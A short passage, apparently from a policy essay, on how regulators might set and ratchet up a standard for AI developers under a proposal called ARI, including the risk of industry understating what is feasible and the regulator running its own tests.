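Officials may also set a standard low at first if they can't lower it later without proving that the public would be no worse off. Rather than risk setting it at 99 per cent and finding that unworkable, they might begin at 90 and promise to raise it at the next review, when the companies will tell them, perhaps truthfully, that 90 is the most anyone can do. ARI anticipates part of this problem. The regulator would not be bound by industry custom, and if a single developer showed it could do better, the regulator would have grounds to demand more from everyone. But that developer would be exposing itself and its competitors to a stricter rule, so the regulator will probably need to run its own tests to find out what is feasible.
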